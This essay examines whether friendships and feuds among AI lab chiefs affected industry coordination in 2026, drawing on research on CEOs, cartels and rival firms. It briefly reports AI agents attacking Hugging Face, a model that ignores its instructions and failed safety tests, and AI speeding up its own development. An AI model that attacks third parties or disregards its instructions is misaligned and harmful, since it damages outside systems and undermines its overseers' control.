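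Fitza used data on the 1,500 largest American companies from 1993 to 2012, according to Carrier Management (2015). Fierce Healthcare's *The 'CEO effect' overblown, researcher says* reports that he attributed more than 70 per cent of the measured CEO effect to luck. If the same share of Quigley's 25 per cent were luck, less than 8 per cent would be left for the chief executives themselves, although the two estimates come from different samples.

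Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied with a statistical model that accounts for how few years each executive serves. It put the CEO effect at about 22 per cent in real data and 0.1 per cent in randomly generated data, which suggests that simple luck does not explain the result. *How much do CEOs really matter?* (Fitza, 2016) answered that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect was almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method was used. Luck can look much like good management when it lasts for years, for instance when a company happens to own the right patent. The dispute remains unsettled, so no exact percentage is reliable.

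### Founders and powerful chiefs

Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) provide the evidence closest to the lab chiefs' situation in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*. They reasoned that a group's decision is a compromise, so its members' mistakes partly cancel out. If four equally influential executives make independent errors of the same typical size, the average of their judgements typically has an error half as large. When a chief decides alone, nothing offsets his errors, so his company's results should vary more, both for better and for worse.

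They tested this on 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the company, was the only executive on its board, or also held its other top titles. Being a founder mattered most. The standard deviation of monthly share returns averaged 9.4 percentage points across the sample, and having a founder in charge raised it by about 2.1 points, or 22 per cent. These estimates allow for the company's age, size, debt and industry.

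All three kinds of power had virtually no effect in industries that leave executives little choice, such as oil refining, but a clear effect in industries that allow more. AI labs did not exist in the 1990s, but they would surely belong in the second group, since their chiefs decide what to build, when to release it and how much to spend on computing.

Founders were chief executives in only 9 per cent of the sample's company-years. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a company's performance can affect whether its founder remains in charge. *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance* (2005), a companion paper by the same researchers, pointed out that earlier work had largely ignored this effect. A founder may also choose a risky business, and would then have volatile results even if he deferred to his colleagues.

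Still, this result agrees with two very different studies. Leaders' deaths changed growth most in autocracies without parties, and leaders' illnesses hurt profits most in family firms and firms without boards. In both, a leader had more influence where fewer people could overrule him. A rival therefore has more reason to study Elon Musk's character than Sundar Pichai's, and should expect both better and worse surprises from Musk.

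### A leader's effect and a relationship's effect

These studies of companies measure how leaders affect their own organisations, so they don't show whether relationships between leaders matter. Even if Sam Altman decided every detail of OpenAI's training schedule, his opinion of Dario Amodei might not affect any of it.

The difference is easier to see with numbers. Suppose cooperation between two organisations has a score

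Y = a + b + r,

where a depends on the first leader, b on the second, and r on something particular to that pair. Studies of deaths and illness tell us about a or b. To find r, a researcher has to see how the same leaders get on with different counterparts.

| | Counterpart B | Counterpart C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader A | 8 | 5 |
| Leader D | 6 | 3 |

Here replacing B with C lowers the score by 3 points whoever is on the other side, so B is easier to deal with and relationships explain none of the drop. If D and C scored 5 instead of 3, the same replacement would lower A's score by 3 points but D's by only 1, and relationships would account for the 2-point difference. Bush's replacement of Reagan in 1989 provides half of such a comparison. The other half would require both presidents to have negotiated with another Soviet leader in similar conditions, and neither did.

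The evidence on discretion does apply to AI lab chiefs. A leader's trust in a rival matters only if he has the discretion to act on it. Research on founders and unconstrained autocrats suggests that some lab chiefs have at least as much discretion as a Cold War leader did, but it doesn't show whether they would use it to cooperate.

### Ties between rival companies

A smaller body of research directly examines relationships between companies' leaders. *Cooperative or Controlling?* (1999), by Ranjay Gulati and James Westphal, studied large American companies connected by a shared director, using surveys of executives and directors and records of joint ventures. A shared director made a joint venture between two companies more likely when the chief executive and board worked together on strategy, but less likely when the board mainly policed the chief executive, apparently because the tie then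 spread distrust. The study can't rule out that companies already inclined to cooperate chose directors in common, but it shows that contact can damage trust as well as build it.

American law generally bars one person from being a director of two large competing companies, so rival labs could not copy this arrangement, but their leaders could still become friends. In *Friendships among Competitors in the Sydney Hotel Industry*, Paul Ingram and Peter Roberts (2000) asked the managers of 40 hotels which rival managers were their friends. Hotels whose managers had more such friends earned more per available room, and the benefit was larger when those friends were also friends with each other. Some of the gain was harmless, since a full hotel could send guests to a friend's, but some probably came from less price-cutting. Successful managers may also attract more friends, which would exaggerate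 the effect.

In a closer precedent from Silicon Valley, company leaders agreed to restrain competition and enforced the deal through personal contact. In the 2000s Apple, Google and several other companies had understandings not to recruit each other's staff. Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, threatened Google's co-founder Sergey Brin with "war" in 2005 if Google hired from one of his teams. In 2007 he complained to Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, who was also an Apple director, that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer. Google dismissed the recruiter.

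When Jobs proposed a similar arrangement to Palm, its chief executive, Edward Colligan, refused and told him it was probably illegal. The Justice Department sued six of the companies in 2010 and settled at once. In 2015, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle a lawsuit in which employees used the executives' emails as evidence. The episode suggests that a few powerful chief executives can restrain competition for years without a formal contract. But they could easily detect cheating, because people notice when a recruiter calls, whereas AI company founders would not notice a rival's secret training run.

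The emails also illustrate a risk that Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner found in *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (1993), a study of price-fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. Executives who dealt directly with more fellow conspirators were more likely to be convicted, since more people could testify against them.

Cartels offer the largest record of secret cooperation between competitors. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed decades of research and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some survived for decades. Cheating ended some, but new competitors and changing market conditions were more common problems. The average leaves out cartels that nobody discovered, which may have lasted longer.

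The same economists examined roughly eighty recent international cartels in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011). Cartels were less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when demand changed, and more likely to break up if they punished suspected cheats. This suggests that relying on punishment alone is risky when members may accuse each other wrongly. It doesn't refute the repeated-game model, in which a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out.

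The longest-lasting cartels generally monitored compliance rather than relying on friendship. European makers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in plastics, ran a cartel from 1971 to the end of the 1990s. Although their executives had met regularly for years, they paid a Swiss consultancy to store their secret agreements, collect their sales figures and calculate which firms had strayed from the agreed shares.

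## Did friendships and feuds among lab chiefs shape events in 2026?

Several of the lab chiefs used to work together, so they know each other better than most heads of rival companies do. They have also quarrelled in public for years. Three episodes in the autumn of 2026 offer some evidence of whether those quarrels affect what their companies agree to.

### Old colleagues

Musk and Altman helped launch OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google. Musk left in 2018, reportedly after the board rejected his bid to run it. According to Fortune (November 2023), he said he had left on good terms but later complained that OpenAI had become a profit-maximising company under Microsoft's control. Asked about the falling-out, Altman cited "disagreement, mistrust, egos". He added that disagreements grow more bitter the closer people are to wanting the same thing, and Fortune (December 2023) quotes him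 comparing this to fights within sects and religious orders. By spring 2026 the two men were facing each other in court.

Amodei also left OpenAI to start a competitor. According to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said he wanted to build a model people could trust more. By early 2026 he and Altman were openly hostile. Altman called one of Anthropic's Super Bowl campaigns "clearly dishonest", and at a summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, the two refused to hold hands for a group photograph. Fortune (2026) treated the feud as important because governments were doing little to regulate AI and the world was relying on these companies to regulate themselves.

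Amodei gets on better with Hassabis, whom he has reportedly said he has known for 15 years. The World Economic Forum (2026) put the two on stage together at Davos in January. Google's stake in Anthropic gives both men another reason to be civil.

New York magazine published an article about these relationships on 19 April, according to Ground News' *The AI Industry Is Run By People Who Despise Each Other* (2026). In an extract carried by Daily Intelligencer, the article's author, John Herrman, described an industry full of "petty resentments, estrangements, and raging blood-feuds". He thought the hostility undermined what the chiefs were telling the public about AI. The article discussed Altman, Musk, Amodei and Hassabis. Less than five months later, all four publicly backed the same idea within nine hours.

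### Nine hours in September

The men who endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September promised little. Musk's endorsement was the post "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Altman went further and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI later kept part of that promise.

The speed of the replies does not show whether the four had spoken beforehand. Nine hours is enough time to read an essay and answer it, though advance copies would also have led to quick replies. Subscribers are now suing the companies, alleging that the day's events were a conspiracy, so none of the four has much reason to volunteer his private messages.

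The reasons Amodei gave for writing the essay did not include his opinion of his rivals. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two, if labs used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He was also alarmed that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

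That incident embarrassed Altman's company, and Amodei could have used it against him. Instead, Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss it as one company's failure, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. This may have made it easier for Altman to agree with him, but it was also prudent, since Anthropic had its own incidents to explain.

Employees had also made the idea easier to endorse. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the July staff statement, and his essay linked to it. A chief who rejected the idea in September would have contradicted some of his own staff, while one who endorsed it gave up very little. Someone with no history with Amodei would probably have endorsed the essay too if he had been running OpenAI that week, with the same staff and the same incident to live down.

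### The regulator that Zuckerberg opposed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already tried for something stronger, a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. The plan failed after Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk told Trump they opposed it, according to SBS's *젠슨황·저커버그 vs 아모데이…백악관서 AI 위험 설전*. Zuckerberg made his case to the president by phone in August, according to Politico reporting cited in 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*.

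Altman and Amodei were on the same side in this dispute, even though they had not shaken hands in India. Musk's position is less clear. He had publicly praised Hassabis's proposal for a body of this kind, but if SBS is right, what he told the president did not match that praise.

Each chief's relationship with Trump mattered most here. A president can create a regulator or refuse to, so a chief who can reach him by phone does not need to persuade his competitors. But Zuckerberg's access may not have decided the outcome, because Trump was already sceptical of AI regulation and could well have rejected the plan without the call.

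### A draft from a state dinner

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also began with a conversation, when Zuckerberg sat next to US House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, was the first to trace the accord to their talk. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and sent a draft to the other executives, and Huang helped win them over.

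According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Politico confirmed this account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. So the chiefs dealt with each other privately before this agreement. Altman was also at the dinner, and a photo shows him talking to Zuckerberg, but what they discussed is not public.

The result was a single page of about 300 words. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* summarises what it asks of companies that develop or deploy frontier models:

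- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reviewers' reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. The accord has no penalties or timeline. Its only statement on future regulation is that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

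Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman did not sign in person, but this is weak evidence of a feud, because Brockman already ran OpenAI's daily operations and could sign on its behalf. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that Altman told CNBC that day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, came to the lunch where the executives agreed the text, but neither signed. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, did not sign either.

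The lunch was less friendly than the group appearance outside the White House afterwards. When Amodei raised safety concerns, Zuckerberg replied that the best way to address them was for the whole industry to put the principles into practice. After the meal, a smaller group moved to the Roosevelt Room to settle the wording. There, Huang and other executives asked Amodei why he spoke in such extreme terms in public, and he answered that it was important to be honest about what the models could do. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, and 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026) recounts its report at length. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, adds that Huang led the push to rename the technology. Trump then told government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial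 intelligence".

Amodei signed anyway, within hours of that argument. He had reasons to sign whatever he thought of Huang. External auditors resembled the embedded evaluators he was already promoting, and in his November essay he cited the accord as support for such evaluators. He had also dined with Trump two days earlier, in their first face-to-face talks. The American Bazaar's *Trump, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei meet for White House dinner* (2026) described the dinner as taking place amid continuing tension between Anthropic and the administration, and refusing to sign would have made that tension worse. The administration wanted to answer public fears about AI without a new law.

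Personal contact shaped the accord's wording more than its existence. A similar pledge might well have appeared without Zuckerberg, since Trump and most of the companies had a use for one. But Zuckerberg, who believed that each lab should set its own pace, wrote the draft, and the accord does not mention pace. If Amodei had been sitting next to Johnson, the draft might have mentioned it, but Huang, Zuckerberg and perhaps Trump would then have had a reason not to sign.

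Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, thought the accord gave the labs permission to meet and agree on safety standards. That permission could matter more than the accord's text if the meetings help the chiefs learn what to expect of each other. However, a president's signature does not by itself protect those conversations from an antitrust suit. There was also early turnover among the chiefs when Huang, who had helped gather the signatures, resigned from Nvidia on 12 November. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Trump later intervened to reinstate him after a sharp fall in the market.

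### Two plans on 30 November

Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's proposal came out separately on the same day. Amodei asked Congress for a law, while OpenAI asked rival labs to agree on thresholds and to publish the perplexity of their models, as it had done.

The chiefs agreed on even less than in September, because each now had a detailed plan that the other had not endorsed. Amodei's essay also gave a reason to reject OpenAI's plan. He wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Thresholds that the labs adopted among themselves would be self-regulation of this kind unless a government later took them over.

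The two companies published on the same day, but their chiefs would presumably have chosen the same measure, or at least the same audience, if they had coordinated the content. They may have agreed only on the date, or not spoken at all. Both companies were also responding to the same events. Models had kept improving through the autumn, and OpenAI's chief scientist had presented the perplexity measure in public eight days earlier, so Anthropic did not need a private channel to learn about it.

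By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had nevertheless signed a joint statement with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle. It urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the US government was urging the same thing. The feud between Altman and Amodei did not stop their companies from signing, but neither company lost its place in the AI race by doing so, and the statement's advice was mostly for other people.

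### Who sided with whom

If personal relationships determined positions, friends would have taken the same side and enemies opposite sides. The table compares the positions of four pairs in the autumn's main disputes.

| Pair | Relationship | A regulator like FINRA | A coordinated slowdown | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Amodei | Hostile | Both companies in favour | Both in favour | Both companies signed |
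| Musk and Altman | Hostile, and opponents in court | Musk against, OpenAI in favour | Both in favour | Both companies signed |
| Amodei and Hassabis | Friendly | Both companies in favour | Both in favour | Both companies signed |
| Zuckerberg and Huang | Allies | Both against | Both against | Both signed |

The two friendly pairs agreed on everything, but so did Altman and Amodei. Agreement may also cause friendship. Zuckerberg and Huang probably worked together on the accord because both disliked the alternatives. Four pairs are too few to prove anything, especially since some people appear in more than one pair. But each chief's views on regulation and his company's interests predict his positions at least as well as his friendships do.

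### Why isn't this easy?

In April 2026, before these events, the AI researcher Katja Grace asked why the lab chiefs found coordination so hard. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, four of the people apparently caught in the AI race, had said that AI posed a huge and imminent risk to humanity. They were rich, powerful and clever, and one of them had been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Theories of arms races make coordination sound almost impossible, but Grace asked what exactly would stop the four from pausing if they talked and decided that they all wanted to.

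She argued that the chiefs were unusually well placed to get the cooperation they would need from other people, and that they had solved harder problems than verification and policing. They would also need China's leader to cooperate, and she saw no reason to assume that he would refuse to talk or did not care about the danger to his own country. She concluded that the chiefs were not trying as hard as they could.

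Some who replied made the borrowed-power argument that the chiefs were not free to stop. Others doubted that the chiefs wanted to stop. People who reach the top of an AI company have usually spent years being rewarded for single-minded devotion to progress, so they may struggle to see that further progress is against their interests.

A more cynical reply was that the warnings are a kind of marketing. Investors who hear that a product could destroy the world may conclude mainly that it is powerful. OpenAI's September pause and its decision to withdraw a planned release are some evidence against this. But the withdrawn release had failed safety tests, and selling a model that ignores its instructions can also be bad for business.

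Another reply compared the chiefs to governments that go to war because each overestimates its chance of winning. Suppose two labs are competing for a prize worth 10. If they slow down together, they share it and get 5 each. If they race, the winner takes everything, and racing costs each of them 2. At even odds, racing is worth

0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3,

so both should prefer to slow down. But if each chief puts his own chance of winning at 75 per cent, racing looks to him as if it is worth 0.75 × 10 − 2 = 5.5, and both refuse. Their estimates cannot both be right, because the two chances add up to 150 per cent. A chief with accurate odds might also refuse if he cares mostly about being first. If half the prize is worth only 2 to him, then racing is worth more to him even at even odds.

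Friendship would help with the first problem only if the chiefs were willing to compare their estimates honestly, and it would not help with the second.

According to the reply that bears most directly on personal relationships, a deal with Altman does not appeal to Musk because he already made one in 2015 and believes Altman broke it. Game theorists would call this Altman's reputation with Musk, and a different head of OpenAI would not inherit all of it. Musk could endorse the same essay as Altman in September because doing so did not require him to rely on Altman.

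The four people Grace named have converged since April, faster than most of her critics would have predicted. But she left out Zuckerberg, who does not accept that the industry should coordinate its pace. Her argument explains why people who share a fear should be able to cooperate, but it does not address how they should deal with a competitor who does not share it.

### Two readings of the autumn

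One reading is that personal relationships count for little. Altman and Amodei had been trading insults since at least the start of the year, yet their companies backed the same regulator, promised the same kind of evaluators and signed the same accord. The Hugging Face incident, the staff statement and pressure from Washington affected all of them at once, which explains the convergence even if the chiefs felt no differently about each other.

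On the other reading, the autumn did little to test whether the chiefs trusted each other. A chief can praise a rival's essay, or sign a document that carries no penalties, without trusting him. Trust matters when a promise requires a sacrifice and the other side might break it, and the labs stopped converging when they reached promises of that kind. OpenAI and Anthropic produced competing plans in November, and Altman said publicly that the two companies might not fully understand each other's safety practices. By early December no two labs had announced a binding limit on their pace.

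The second reading is right that statements reveal little about trust when they carry little risk for the speaker, but its explanation of why nothing binding followed is less convincing. Antitrust law discouraged a direct agreement, Zuckerberg opposed one, Trump was hostile to limits, and the labs had no agreed measure of progress. Any of these could have prevented a binding deal, even between close friends. Amodei and Hassabis are on good terms, and their companies have not announced a binding deal either, though the decision at Google would have been Pichai's.

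So the first reading explains what the chiefs did in 2026 better than the second explains what they failed to do. This doesn't show that distrust is unimportant, because other obstacles stopped the labs first.

Removing one of those obstacles would help to separate the two. If the government allowed the labs to discuss pace and they still produced only separate plans, they could no longer blame antitrust law. The terms they refused would then help to show their motives. A chief who distrusts his rivals should accept a limit with thorough inspection and reject the same limit without it, while one who simply wants to win would look for a reason to reject both. If Altman demanded more inspection of Anthropic than of Google for the same 90-day wait, with similar access to both, that would show that his history with Amodei was affecting his terms.

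A change of leader would also be useful evidence. If OpenAI or Anthropic replaced its chief and a rival then accepted terms it had recently turned down, the rival's relationship with the former chief would be an obvious possible reason for the earlier refusal, provided little else had changed in between. Google's change in August is a poor test because the Hugging Face attack and the staff statement had come only weeks earlier.

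The chiefs' own messages would be the most direct evidence. Musk's lawsuit brought Altman's texts from the November 2023 crisis into court. If the subscribers' suit over 12 September gets far enough, their lawyers could ask for the messages Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis sent each other around that day. A message rejecting an offer because of its terms would support the first reading, and one rejecting it because of who made it would support the second.
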